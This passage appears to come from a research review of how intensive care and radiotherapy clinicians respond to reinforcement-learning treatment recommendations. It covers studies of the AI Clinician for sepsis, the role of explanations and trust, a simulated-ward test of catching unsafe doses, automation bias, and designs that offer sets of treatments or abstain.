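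The measure is undefined when the first dose equals the advice, and unstable when the two are close. For example, a doctor who goes from 0.10 to 0.13 after advice of 0.11 has a weight of 3. Averages can also mislead. If half the doctors follow the advice completely and the other half ignore it, the average is 0.5, the same as if every doctor had moved halfway towards the advice.

Doctors also revise their doses without advice. A doctor whose first dose was unusually high tends to lower it on a second look, which brings it closer to almost any sensible recommendation, and under the formula that change counts as an effect of the advice. Niraula and colleagues report that doctors changed their doses more when they had started further from the recommendation (correlations of 0.53 for lung cancer and 0.60 for liver cancer). Part of that correlation would appear even if the advice had no influence,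 because the change and the distance are both measured from the first dose. A comparison group that reconsidered its doses without advice would show how large that part is.

### How 24 clinicians used the AI Clinician's advice

Sivaraman and colleagues studied how clinicians respond to treatment advice when the right answer is unknown. They recruited 24 intensive care clinicians from one American academic hospital system: 15 attending physicians (the most senior grade), three fellows in training, and six advanced practice providers, who are not physicians but also make treatment decisions. They retrained the AI Clinician on data from 18,143 patients with sepsis in MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the Boston database.

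Each clinician worked through four real patient cases from that database on a screen, thinking aloud. For fluid and for vasopressors, they chose whether to start or increase the treatment, reduce or stop it, or leave it unchanged. The researchers picked moments when the system's recommendation differed from what clinicians had most often done for similar patients. They called the system "Sepsis-AI" in case any of the participants knew of the dispute over the original system.

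The order of the patients was random, but the four versions of the screen always came in the same order:

1. **No AI.** The clinician saw only the patient's data.
2. **Text only.** The screen also showed the recommended doses.
3. **Feature explanation.** A chart added the five measurements that had contributed most to the system's classification of the patient.
4. **Alternative treatments.** A chart ranked five possible treatments by the system's estimate of their value, with colours for how often clinicians had used each one.

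On seven-point scales, clinicians rated the advice 0.83 points more useful with the feature explanation than as text alone, and 1.08 points higher for improving their confidence. But their rated confidence in the treatment they had chosen did not differ significantly across the four versions (p = 0.11). They also rated the cases 1.08 points harder with the chart of alternatives than with no AI. The screens always appeared in the same order, so practice or tiredness could explain some of these differences.

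The clinicians' choices changed much less than their ratings. They matched the system on both treatments about 42% of the time, whichever version of the advice they saw, compared with 33% without seeing the advice. With 24 decisions for each version, that is ten matches instead of eight, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Agreement with the attending physicians' majority view fell from 63% without the AI to 50% with it. The advice may have pulled clinicians away from the usual treatment, but the researchers had defined the majority view by what attending physicians chose without the AI, so those choices were bound to match it well. Clinicians who departed from the majority did not usually adopt the AI's recommendation either, as only six of their 36 AI-assisted decisions that did not fully match the majority view fully matched the recommendation.

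The recordings showed why agreement had barely moved. The researchers sorted the clinicians into four patterns according to how the advice had entered their reasoning:

| Pattern | Clinicians | Use of the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 7 | It influenced none of their 21 decisions |
| Negotiate | 12 | They accepted some parts and rejected, changed or delayed others; it had no influence on 18 of 36 decisions |
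| Consider | 3 | They took it whole or not at all, and deferred to it in 3 of 9 decisions |
| Rely | 2 | They accepted at least part of it every time |

In their results section, Sivaraman and colleagues call the last pattern "trust", although it describes a behaviour.

One physician who ignored the advice said it had still made them think more about starting vasopressors, though they gave only fluid. The clinicians who negotiated often accepted the direction of the advice but not the dose or the timing. One agreed with a small dose of norepinephrine but wanted to give fluid first and wait a couple of hours. Another, undecided between fluid and the recommended vasopressor, accepted the system's choice because it was "a coin toss anyway".

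Many of the clinicians' reasons for doubting the system concerned its design. The middle fluid level was 75 millilitres over four hours, which one physician compared to "sprinkling water on her". Eight clinicians expected the system to follow the guidelines, which put fluid before vasopressors. Eleven wanted information the system did not have, for example from an ultrasound scan or raising the patient's legs to see whether more fluid would help.

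Seniority did not explain the patterns. Both clinicians who relied on the advice were attending physicians, and two of the seven who ignored it were not. But the researchers classified each clinician from only three AI-assisted decisions, so one who ignored all three recommendations might have accepted a fourth. The study is good evidence that partial acceptance is common, but much weaker evidence that half of all clinicians are negotiators.

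### Following half of a recommendation

Negotiation, in which a clinician accepts only part of a system's recommendation, can produce a treatment that nobody has evaluated. Suppose a patient has low blood pressure. Usual care is a litre of fluid, with an estimated value of 50. The system recommends very little fluid together with norepinephrine, which it values at 60. A clinician who worries about fluid on the lungs accepts the advice on fluid but does not want to start norepinephrine yet. The patient now gets very little fluid and no norepinephrine, which was what made it safe to hold back the fluid. The value of this combination might be 30.

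Zhao describes the combination of the system's advice and the clinicians' changes as a joint human–AI policy. Let $h(a\mid s,a')$ be the probability that a clinician gives treatment $a$ to a patient in state $s$ after seeing advice $a'$. If the system's policy $\pi$ recommends one treatment in each state, patients receive treatments according to

$$\pi_J(a\mid s)=h\big(a\mid s,\pi(s)\big)$$

The AI Clinician's designers estimated only the value of $\pi$. They could not estimate the value of $\pi_J$ from the old records because the clinicians in those records had never seen the advice, so $h$ was unknown.

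The AI Clinician's table contains a Q-value for every pair of doses that clinicians had used often enough, including the pair that the negotiating clinician chose. But each Q-value holds only if the policy makes every later decision, and a clinician who changes the recommendation at noon will probably change the next one at four o'clock too.

The clinician's modified plan may still be better than the recommendation. One participant was ready to start a vasopressor as advised, then noticed that the patient had received no fluid and decided to give fluid as well. Sivaraman and colleagues consider negotiation the closest of the four patterns to appropriate reliance, because these clinicians saw several reasonable options and rejected advice for specific reasons. This is plausible, but their study could not test it, since nobody knows how the patients would have done under the treatment the clinicians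 chose.

They suggest designing for negotiation. A system could compare the value of starting two treatments at once with that of starting one after the other, as clinicians already do. It could also recommend only a direction, such as more fluid and no vasopressor, unless the exact dose is known to matter. Either change would bring the policy researchers evaluate closer to the one patients receive.

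### The surveys' argument for explanations

The surveys argue that explanations help clinicians understand a system, that understanding it leads them to trust it, that trust leads them to adopt it, and that adoption improves patients' outcomes. Perera and colleagues call explainability a key requirement for moving RL from the laboratory to the clinic. The surveys' argument sounds reasonable, but it depends on all four steps being true.

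*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations affect doctors' decisions. The research team included three of the AI Clinician's designers. After four practice cases, each of 86 intensive care doctors set fluid and vasopressor doses for 12 patients. For some patients they saw only the clinical data. For others they also saw the doses that other doctors had given in similar cases, the AI Clinician's recommendation, or the recommendation with an explanation. Different doctors saw different versions of each case, so the researchers could compare the doses they chose.

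| Information added | Difference in fluid (ml per hour) | Difference in vasopressor (micrograms per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI recommendation | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI recommendation with explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

The AI's advice changed prescriptions significantly compared with the clinical data alone, and adding an explanation did not increase the effect. The effect of other doctors' doses was not statistically significant. The figures are absolute differences, which treat 50 millilitres more and 50 millilitres less as the same, so they do not show that doctors moved towards the advice. Some difference would also appear between two groups of doctors who saw identical screens. The comparison between advice with and without an explanation is more informative because both figures have these limitations.

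The doctors also took about as long over a case with the explanation (83 seconds) as with the recommendation alone (79 seconds), so they may not have studied the explanation closely. Other possible reasons, according to Nagendran and colleagues, are that the advice alone had already persuaded everyone open to persuasion, or that the explanation was too basic.

Neither experiment could have detected whether explanations helped doctors tell good recommendations from bad ones, because nobody knew which recommendations were good. Suppose that 50 of 100 recommendations are good, and that doctors without an explanation follow 25 good ones and 25 bad ones. If explanations led them to follow 40 good ones and 10 bad ones, care would improve a great deal, but they would still follow 50 in total.

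To detect whether clinicians follow bad advice, researchers have to include recommendations they know to be bad. Jacobs and colleagues (2021) did this with antidepressants in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, relying on five specialists to judge which recommendations were right. According to Nagendran and colleagues, the explanations did not protect clinicians from the wrong ones. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* cites substantial evidence that a recommendation with a simple explanation can lead people to accept incorrect advice, and argues that the form of help should vary with the person and the decision. Neither paper is about RL treatment advice, but both give reason to doubt that explanations will stop clinicians from following such advice when it is wrong.

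### Whether explanations give understanding

The usual explanations rank the features, such as blood pressure or lactate, that contributed most to a result. The best-known method, SHAP, divides a model's output among its inputs. Suppose a model puts the risk of death at 20% for an average patient, 35% given only low blood pressure, 30% given only high lactate, and 55% given both. Low blood pressure adds 15 points if it is counted first and 25 if it is counted after lactate, so SHAP assigns it the average, 20. Lactate gets 15 by the same method, and together they account for the 35-point rise from 20% to 55%. Another method, LIME, fits a simple model to the complex model's outputs for inputs close to a single case.

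Ranking features by their influence works reasonably well for explaining a prediction. But to recommend a treatment, a system compares the values of several options, and a feature can change those values a lot without changing the choice. Suppose fluid has a value of 40 and a vasopressor 45 when lactate is normal, and high lactate lowers them to 10 and 15. Lactate would rank near the top of a chart explaining either value because it changes both by 30 points, but the system recommends the vasopressor in both cases.

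The values also depend on what the system predicts will happen later. It may recommend a vasopressor because it predicts that fluid would help for four hours and then collect in the lungs. A list of current measurements leaves out both the rejected treatment and its predicted harm. Perera and colleagues similarly say that SHAP and LIME are limited in capturing long-term dependencies and the reasons for decisions over a course of treatment.

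A more basic problem with the explanations in the two AI Clinician experiments was that they did not explain the recommended dose. Sivaraman and colleagues trained a separate model for each of the system's 750 patient groups to predict whether a patient belonged to it, then applied SHAP to that model. The resulting chart showed why the patient was in the group, but not why the system recommended a particular treatment for that group. Sivaraman and colleagues acknowledge that this limited the chart's usefulness.

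Nagendran and colleagues ranked features by how close the patient's value was to the group's average. A normal temperature could therefore rank first for patients in two groups with opposite recommendations, if the average temperature in both groups was normal. Several doctors said the features did not seem physiologically plausible. In the study by Sivaraman and colleagues, one clinician understood the chart well enough to see that it did not explain why low blood urea should lead to fluid rather than a vasopressor, and rejected the advice.

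A more convincing chart might not have been better, because, as Zhao warns, a plausible explanation may not reflect the system's reasoning. Sivaraman and colleagues tried several combinations of models and explanation methods and noted that the one they used gave more "clinically sensible explanations" than the others. Choosing this way is natural, but it favors plausibility. If the system had grouped patients for a bad reason, the method that revealed it would have looked less sensible and might not have been chosen.

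Researchers can partly test whether an explanation is faithful by changing the input. If an explanation attributes a high dose to the patient's lactate, lowering only the lactate value in the data should change the recommendation. If it does not, the explanation is misleading, even if it sounds sensible.

### Explanations made for reinforcement learning

Some explanations are based on the quantities an RL system uses to choose an action. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, a simulated-ward experiment with invented recommendations, used four kinds of explanation. One described in words how much higher the recommended action's Q-value was than the alternatives'. The others gave the predicted change in short-term mortality, the five most important features, and the three past examples that had most influenced the learning.

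The gap between Q-values shows a clinician how much the choice of treatment is predicted to matter, which the recommendation alone does not. Suppose the best treatment has a value of 71 and the next best 70. With the AI Clinician's rewards, and ignoring discounting, one point is worth half a percentage point of survival, so the clinician can choose either with little predicted difference. If the next best has a value of 45, the predicted difference is 13 percentage points, and a clinician who disagrees with the recommendation has good reason to reconsider. Sivaraman and colleagues noticed that the AI Clinician often gave several treatments similar values, so they added the chart of alternatives. Some clinicians found it the most persuasive part of the screen. Others objected to seeing what their colleagues usually did, because it might steer beginners towards common mistakes.

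Perera and colleagues list further explanation methods, which summarise whole courses of treatment, pick out the decisions that mattered most, or group patients by what the policy recommends for them. They add that many of these methods were designed for artificial environments and that few suit noisy clinical data. These methods are also hard to add to existing systems. Sivaraman and colleagues found that RL explanation methods generally require either a different way of training the policy or an accurate model of how patients respond to treatment. Researchers have no such model for sepsis, and much of the dispute over the AI Clinician stems from that.

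An explanation of this kind can be faithful to the system and still mislead, because it has the same errors as the values it is based on. For example, in the radiotherapy study, the ARCliDS software plotted the estimated chance of controlling the tumour against the estimated chance of complications for a range of doses. For liver cancer, the estimated chance of control hardly changed with the dose. Niraula and colleagues attribute this to the training data, which contained very few failures because 95 of the 99 patients had their tumours controlled.

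The doctor who lowered a dose from 7 to 4 gray gave this flat curve as a reason, remarking that tumour control was "near identical per dose". The curve correctly displayed what the model had learned, but with only four failures among 99 patients, the model could not show that a lower dose was as effective. A doctor would have needed to know how few failures there were to judge how far to trust the curve.

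### Whether understanding gives trust

A clinician who understands a system better may justifiably trust it less. For example, someone who learns that the AI Clinician averages blood pressure over four hours has good reason to doubt its advice about a patient whose pressure fell ten minutes ago. If the aim is appropriate reliance, an explanation that lowers trust in such a case has worked, although the surveys' argument implies that it has failed.

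Clinicians ask for explanations. Micocci, Kettley-Linsell and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Integration of AI in Sepsis Management*, interviewed eight or nine (the paper gives both numbers) doctors and nurses in London about the AI Clinician. The participants wanted a clear rationale for the system's results. One senior nurse could not understand why it continued a small vasopressor dose after the patient's blood pressure had reached its target.

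The clinicians also preferred recommendations that matched their own view. One junior doctor said that on a night shift they would follow the system only if it agreed with them and seemed sensible, and that they would rather ask a colleague. If doctors follow a system only when they already agree with it, it cannot correct their mistakes, though it can still reassure them.

Evidence of benefit may do more for trust than an explanation. Several of the clinicians interviewed by Sivaraman and colleagues said their trust would depend on what they had read beforehand about the system's methods and results, and one mentioned a study in a leading journal showing better outcomes. Nagendran and colleagues asked doctors how important different kinds of evidence would be to their use of an AI system. Randomised trials scored 3.33 out of 5 and observational evidence 3.01. Trainees rated the usefulness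 of the system's explanations at 2.22 out of 5, and senior doctors at 1.97. The comparison is rough, because one question was about the importance of hypothetical evidence and the other about the usefulness of explanations the doctors had just seen. But once trials have shown that a drug is effective, clinicians often accept it without knowing exactly how it works.

### Whether trust leads to use

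Doctors' stated views on AI have been a poor predictor of how they use its advice. Nagendran and colleagues found no significant association between doctors' enthusiasm for AI and how close their doses came to the recommendation. Doctors who rated the explanations as useful did not follow the explained advice more closely either. The advice changed doctors' prescriptions, but after the experiment trainees rated their likelihood of using such a system at only 2.55 out of 5, and senior doctors rated theirs at 2.16.

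This is a problem for Perera and colleagues' suggestion that researchers judge explanations by measures such as the clinician's confidence in the decision. An explanation could score well on confidence without improving any decision, even if it made doctors more confident in a mistake.

In the radiotherapy study, by contrast, doctors' trust in each recommendation correlated with how close their final dose was to it (0.59 for lung cancer and 0.70 for liver cancer). Trust in a particular recommendation is more specific than enthusiasm for AI and may well predict behaviour better. But doctors gave their trust ratings on the same page as their final doses, and a doctor who has just chosen the recommended dose is unlikely to report distrusting it. The correlation would also arise if doctors trusted advice that matched what they had already decided.

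One doctor's comments in that study suggest a different influence, prior medical evidence. This doctor changed two doses for liver cancer but none for lung cancer. The doctor explained that several high-quality trials had found no benefit from raising the lung cancer dose, so it was "hard to have any confidence in these recommendations". Explaining how the software worked would not have answered this objection.

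Research on other clinical decision support gives a broader view of use in practice, although most of these systems apply guidelines or fixed rules rather than RL. *Do providers use computerized clinical decision support systems?* (Kouri, Yamada et al., 2022) combined 55 studies covering 3,607 clinicians and other providers, who used the systems in 34.2% of the cases where they could have. The true figure may be lower, because only 12.4% of otherwise eligible studies reported use, and researchers have less reason to report that nobody used their system.

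The reviewers tested 52 features as possible predictors of use, including whether a system presented its reasoning or cited research when it gave advice. Neither that feature nor any other feature of the content significantly predicted use. Use was higher where developers had formally checked the quality of the patient data behind the advice, and where they had addressed other obstacles to the behaviour they wanted, such as the cost of a medicine. Because the reviewers tested many features across few studies, these two findings need confirmation. The review does not support treating a lack of explanations as the main obstacle to use, though it does not prove that explanations have no effect.

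### How acceptance changes over time

All three experiments with RL advice were brief, and clinicians' views may change once they use a system routinely. In *A systematic review of clinicians' acceptance and use of clinical decision support systems over time*, Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2025) grouped the findings of 67 papers on hospital systems by how long ago the systems had been introduced. Forty-five of the papers covered systems based on guidelines, rules or similar knowledge, and only 13 covered systems that used AI or machine learning.

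Usefulness and fit with clinicians' work mattered at every stage. Clinicians' perceptions of the results, such as safer care or less work, came up more often in the first year. Personal factors, such as trust, confidence and habit, came up more often after six months. Five years or more after a system was introduced, clinicians described ways of working around its limitations.

Trust was one factor among many. Individual factors, including trust, made up 12% of those reported, compared with 44% for features of the system itself. The percentages measure how often researchers reported a factor, not how strongly it affected use. Most of the papers looked at one system at one time, so the differences between early and late periods may partly be differences between systems. Even so, the review gives a reason for caution about RL experiments that last less than an hour. A doctor who ignores a system's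 recommendation at first may come to use the system after seeing it do well, and one who relies on it at first may learn to work around it.

### Whether use improves outcomes

The more often clinicians follow advice, the larger its effect, whether good or bad. Suppose advice changes 20 of every 100 treatment decisions, and each change raises the patient's chance of survival by one percentage point. The average gain is 0.2 points, and it would double if clinicians were persuaded to change 40 decisions. If each change instead lowers the chance of survival by one point, persuading them to change 40 doubles the harm.

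Kouri and colleagues note that earlier reviews of decision support in general found small to moderate improvements in the care that systems targeted and less promising effects on patients' health. They suspect that low use is one reason but acknowledge that researchers have not yet shown that more use leads to better outcomes.

The evidence is thinner still for RL advice. Niraula and colleagues took the doses that doctors had changed and scored them by multiplying the estimated chance of tumour control by the estimated chance of avoiding complications. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score rose by 0.0011 for lung cancer and 0.0059 for liver cancer, but the median for lung cancer fell slightly. These gains are tiny, and because the estimates came from the software that had given the advice, they are not independent evidence that patients would have done better.

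Doctors in that study agreed with one another more after seeing the advice. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the figure for individual doctors rose from 0.10 to 0.20 for lung cancer and from 0.12 to 0.20 for liver cancer, with wide margins of error. Less variation is often a goal in itself, since a patient's dose should not depend on who is on duty, but doctors can also agree on a wrong dose. The AI Clinician's advice did not consistently reduce variation. Nagendran and colleagues found that doctors' prescriptions varied less when the recommended dose was lower than the one doctors gave unaided, and more when it was higher.

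## Whether clinicians catch unsafe recommendations

If a system only gives advice, a clinician can refuse a bad recommendation before it reaches the patient. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* defines this "human in the loop" arrangement as one where a staff member reviews the system's output and decides whether and how to use it. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a broad review of medical AI, this is not enough to make an imperfect system safe when clinicians cannot reliably detect errors, have too little time to question the output, or receive too many recommendations. Even so, people often treat human review as sufficient.

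To oversee a treatment system, a clinician needs:

- authority to refuse a recommendation, and a practical way to stop it
- enough time to check it
- information about the patient that does not come from the system
- the ability to recognise a wrong recommendation
- someone to ask when unsure

Doctors in a simulated-ward experiment at Imperial College London had most of these advantages. They caught most, but not all, of the dangerous recommendations and also refused many safe ones.

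### The simulated ward

In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) had 38 intensive care physicians do a simulated ward round of six patients with sepsis. Each patient was a mannequin with a vital-signs monitor, a paper chart and a handover note, and a researcher played the bedside nurse. The physicians assessed each patient, set fluid and norepinephrine doses for the next hour, and said whether they wanted help from a senior colleague (or a second opinion, if they were senior themselves). A screen then showed the AI's recommended doses with four explanations, and the physicians made both decisions again.

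Finally, the researchers asked whether the physician would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out automatically. They asked this separately because a physician can disagree with a dose without thinking it dangerous.

The team invented the recommendations rather than using a real AI system. Each physician saw four safe recommendations and two unsafe ones. The unsafe ones were extreme overdoses or underdoses, such as a dramatic increase in vasopressor for a patient with leaky, infected heart valves and high blood pressure. The team told the physicians that the system had done well on old records but nobody had tested it prospectively. The first recommendation was always safe, to establish some trust, and the physicians were under no time pressure.

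In 228 trials, physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations (63 of 76) and 29% of the safe ones (44 of 152). The paper's abstract reports 92% for unsafe recommendations because it also counts physicians who asked for another opinion without stopping the advice. It compares this with the 29% for safe recommendations, which excludes such requests, so the two figures are not comparable.

| Physicians | Stopped the unsafe advice | Stopped it or asked for another opinion |
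|---|---|---|
| All | 83% | 92% |
| Less than 5 years in intensive care | 79% | 94% |
| 5 years or more | 83% | 91% |

The team's assumption that a senior doctor would most likely have rejected the unsafe dose is reasonable, although senior physicians in the experiment failed to stop about one unsafe recommendation in six. Juniors and seniors differed by only one or two decisions in stopping unsafe advice. Juniors asked for a second opinion much more often (70% versus 28%), so their results depended more on having someone to ask.

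Doctors can be influenced by a machine's recommended dose even when they refuse to let the machine give it. Physicians changed their own prescriptions in 46% of trials. They changed their vasopressor doses by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after unsafe advice, compared with 0.01 after safe advice. The unsafe doses were further from what physicians had planned, and the weight physicians gave to safe and unsafe advice did not differ significantly. The average for unsafe advice includes physicians who accepted it, so it does not show how much the advice influenced those who stopped the dose.

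For one of the two unsafe recommendations, the nurse then tried up to three times, following a script, to change the physician's mind. Thirty-six of the 38 physicians kept to their decision, but two juniors who had stopped the recommendation agreed to let it go ahead. The sample is too small to estimate how often this would happen on a ward, where the person arguing for the recommendation might be the junior doctor's supervisor.

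### Where the physicians looked

The physicians wore eye-tracking glasses, which produced usable data for 19 of them. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) counted fixations, the moments when the eyes rest on one place. The AI screen drew an average of 962 fixations when the advice was unsafe and 704 when it was safe. Most of the extra attention went to the recommendation itself. The explanations drew an average of 94 fixations with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, but this difference was not statistically significant in this small sample.

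Physicians also did not look back at the patient, chart or monitor significantly more after unsafe advice than after safe advice. They may have recognised the danger from the dose and what they already knew about the patient, without investigating why the system recommended it.

This result does not support the idea that explanations help physicians catch errors, but it is only weak evidence against it. For each patient, the team showed the same four explanations whether the recommendation was safe or unsafe, so physicians could not use them to tell which one they had received. A faithful explanation of a real system's error might have been more useful.

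Nagendran and colleagues also counted blinks, because people tend to blink less when they concentrate. Physicians blinked about 12 times a minute while looking at the patient, chart or monitor, and 24 times a minute while looking at the AI's recommendation and explanations. They rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness, but their ratings of each type of explanation did not correlate with how much they had looked at it. Senior physicians made up 32% of the eye-tracking sample, compared with 55% of the full group.

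### What these rates would mean on a real ward

The same doctors would seem much less discerning with a safer system, because a larger share of the recommendations they stopped would be safe. In the experiment, a third of the recommendations were unsafe, and 63 of the doctors' 107 stops were warranted. Suppose instead that only 20 of 1,000 recommendations were unsafe, and that doctors stopped them at the rates seen in the experiment. They would stop about 17 of the unsafe recommendations and let 3 through. They would also stop 29% of the 980 safe ones, or about 284, so only about 1 in 18 of their stops would be warranted.

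But the 284 refusals may not be mistakes. The physicians with eye-tracking data initially chose fluid doses that differed from the group's average by a mean of 217 millilitres per hour, so a safe recommendation could be far from what a particular doctor had planned. The patient loses nothing from a refusal if both doses are reasonable, but misses some of the system's intended benefit if the system's dose is better.

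The 83% may be too high for real systems because the unsafe doses were deliberately extreme. Even after seeing the advice, physicians chose vasopressor doses that differed from the unsafe recommendations by an average of 0.30 micrograms per kilogram per minute, compared with 0.04 for the safe recommendations. A real policy could instead recommend slightly too much at every step without any single dose looking alarming.

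The procedure probably helped the physicians too, because they had to choose their own doses before seeing the advice and could then compare the two. They also knew that the system was untested and that researchers were watching. A doctor who has seen hundreds of sensible recommendations from an approved system may check the next one less carefully.

Other differences could make doctors on a real ward better at catching errors. They can watch how a patient responds, discuss the case with the team, and correct a bad dose an hour later. The experiment included only one decision per patient, so it could not measure how often doctors would notice and correct an error after treatment began.

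### When a clinician lacks what oversight requires

In the simulation, physicians could stop a recommendation just by saying so. In a hospital, they also need a working control and enough standing to use it. *The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for hospitals, states that the people overseeing a system must have the authority and technical means to adapt or deactivate it. In a human-on-the-loop arrangement, staff review the system's actions only afterwards, so they can prevent further bad doses but not undo one that a pump has already delivered.

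Time is likely to be a bigger obstacle. The AI Clinician works in four-hour steps, so a unit with 12 patients would get 72 recommendations a day. In the simulation, the physicians with eye-tracking data took an average of 5.4 minutes per patient. At that pace, the 72 reviews would take about six and a half hours. Doctors would do some of this work anyway when assessing their patients. But if doctors on a busy ward spend much less time on each review, they will probably check less thoroughly than in the simulation, where physicians caught 83% of extreme errors.

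To catch an unsafe recommendation, a clinician also needs information that is independent of the system's. If a faulty sensor reads far below the patient's true blood pressure, the system may recommend more vasopressor, and a doctor who checks the same monitor will see reason to agree. Measuring the pressure again with a cuff would expose the error. A doctor cannot check a prediction of 90-day survival this way. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer to an algorithm more when its output is harder to verify.

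Even with time and good information, clinicians can fail to recognise an error. One reason is automation bias, or accepting automated advice too readily. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system credible, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. The drop was smaller among very experienced radiologists, from 82.3% to 45.5%.

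Clinicians can also accept advice that they distrust. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) tested 68 clinicians, 59 of them nurses, on short written cases with an AI's diagnosis and recommendation. The participants trusted the incorrect recommendations less than the correct ones, but they still accepted half of them (374 of 748). They also rejected 16% of the correct ones. Nurses do not normally make these diagnoses, so the rate may be different for intensive care doctors setting doses.

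Physicians did better in a larger experiment on sepsis. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, first checked an AI system against the records of 6,928 patients. Its recommendations improved on the original treatment overall but were significantly worse in complex cases. They then gave 228 American critical care physicians its imperfect advice on six complex decisions. Physicians who saw a simple recommendation chose the optimal treatment 56.3% of the time, whereas they would have chosen it 31.8% of the time if they had followed every recommendation.

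This is good evidence that physicians do not simply copy bad advice, although they still failed to choose the optimal treatment in more than 40% of decisions. The comparison does not show that the advice helped, because 31.8% is the score for following every recommendation, not the score for physicians working alone.

Clinicians trained in AI can still be misled by its errors. NEJM Clinician reports a trial in which 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed written cases with optional help from ChatGPT. Those offered advice with deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those offered advice without them.

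Warnings about particular cases may work better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial with 72 physicians. One group saw ChatGPT's answers with its overall accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating of each answer, derived from three other language models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than physicians who saw only the answers (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This would be difficult to copy for sepsis doses because there is no answer key for measuring a dosing policy's accuracy. Several policies trained on the same records could also agree on the same mistake.

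A doctor who is unsure can ask a colleague for help, but only if one is available. The Imperial team recorded requests for help without having anyone answer them, so the experiment does not show how long help would take or how good it would be. On a night shift, the senior doctor may be at home or with another patient. A senior who sees the AI's recommendation before assessing the patient may also be influenced by it, which would make their check less independent.

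### Offering several acceptable treatments

A single recommended dose hides from the clinician how little may separate it from the alternatives. In Tang, Modi and colleagues (2020), in *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, the system instead recommends a set of treatments with nearly equal estimated value, and the clinician chooses among them using information it lacks, such as side effects or the patient's wishes. The set for state $s$ is

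$$\pi(s)=\{a: Q^{\pi}(s,a)\ge(1-\zeta)\,V^{*}(s)\}$$

Here $V^{*}(s)$ is the value of the best available treatment, and $\zeta$ is the share of that value the designers are willing to give up. If the best treatment is worth 80 and $\zeta$ is 0.05, a treatment must be worth at least 76 to enter the set.

The clinician will choose again at the next step, so a system that assumed perfect choices from then on could allow a 5% loss at every step. Over 14 steps, the value could fall to 0.95<sup>14</sup>, or about 49%, of the best possible. Tang and colleagues therefore calculate $Q^{\pi}$ as if the clinician will pick the least valuable treatment in every later set. This also partly solves the problem of evaluating a policy that clinicians modify, because the estimate covers any choice within the sets.

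The researchers tested the method on records of 20,940 patients with sepsis, with $\zeta$ set to 0.05. Half of the patient states had more than one acceptable treatment, often similar amounts of fluid. The sets had an estimated value of 84 or 90, depending on the estimator, compared with about 92 for the single best treatment and 73 for the doctors' care. These off-policy estimates have the usual weaknesses. The mathematical guarantee applies only when patients can never return to an earlier state, but in this model they can.

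Sicker patients had fewer alternatives on average. Tang and colleagues suggest that the choice of treatment matters less when a patient is stable. But the definition of an alternative also contributes to this result, since a 5% margin is 4 points for a state worth 80 and 1 point for a state worth 20.

In some states, the model rated very high doses of both drugs as nearly equivalent to no treatment. Tang and colleagues suggest that these patients were so ill that either choice led to a similar outcome. Confounding could produce the same pattern if the sickest patients within a state received the highest doses. A clinician who saw both options in the same set of recommendations would have good reason to doubt the model.

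*Set-Valued Policy Learning* (Fuentes-Vicente, Even and colleagues, 2026) bases the set of acceptable treatments on uncertainty instead of a fixed margin. Suppose treatment A has an estimated value between 55 and 75, B between 50 and 70, and C between 30 and 50. The system drops C because its highest estimated value is below A's lowest. It keeps B because B could still be better than A. Applied to 18,538 cycles of fertility treatment, a related method identified several acceptable hormone doses for most patients, so a doctor could choose the lowest to reduce the risk of overstimulating the ovaries.

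A set of recommended treatments can also be safe but too large to be useful. In one simulation by Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues, a method always included a best treatment, but it recommended an average of 3.45 of the four available. A set's value also depends on which treatment clinicians choose from it. The researchers estimated this value by assuming that clinicians would choose at random or follow past habits, but did not test it with clinicians.

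Giving clinicians more freedom may not improve their decisions. In the 2026 sepsis experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues, physicians given less prescriptive advice chose the optimal treatment 42.9% of the time, compared with 56.3% for those given a simple recommendation. The researchers think a definite recommendation, even a poor one, prompted physicians to reconsider their assessment. Offering a set of near-equivalent treatments may work differently, but designers should test it against a single recommendation before assuming it makes oversight easier.

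### Declining to recommend

A system can also abstain when it is too uncertain, leaving the decision to the clinician. Zhao argues that uncertainty should change what a system does. It might collect more information, restrict the options or refer the case to a person, instead of showing the same recommendation with an error margin.

*From Observational Data to Clinical Recommendations* (2025) describes a common rule in which the system abstains if the range of uncertainty around a treatment's estimated benefit includes zero. For example, if a vasopressor's estimated survival benefit is 4 percentage points, with a range from 2 to 6, the system recommends the drug. If the range is from −1 to 9, the system abstains because the drug might do harm.

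Another approach is to train the algorithm to abstain when it is uncertain. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) scores abstaining as the value of a random guess plus a small bonus. Suppose one of two treatments is worth 60, the other is worth 50, and the bonus is 2. Abstaining is then worth 57. If the algorithm's choice has a 55% chance of being the better treatment, recommending it is worth 0.55 × 60 + 0.45 × 50 = 55.5 on average, so the algorithm abstains. At 90%, recommending is worth 59, so it recommends. A larger bonus raises the certainty required for a recommendation, so the algorithm leaves more cases to doctors.

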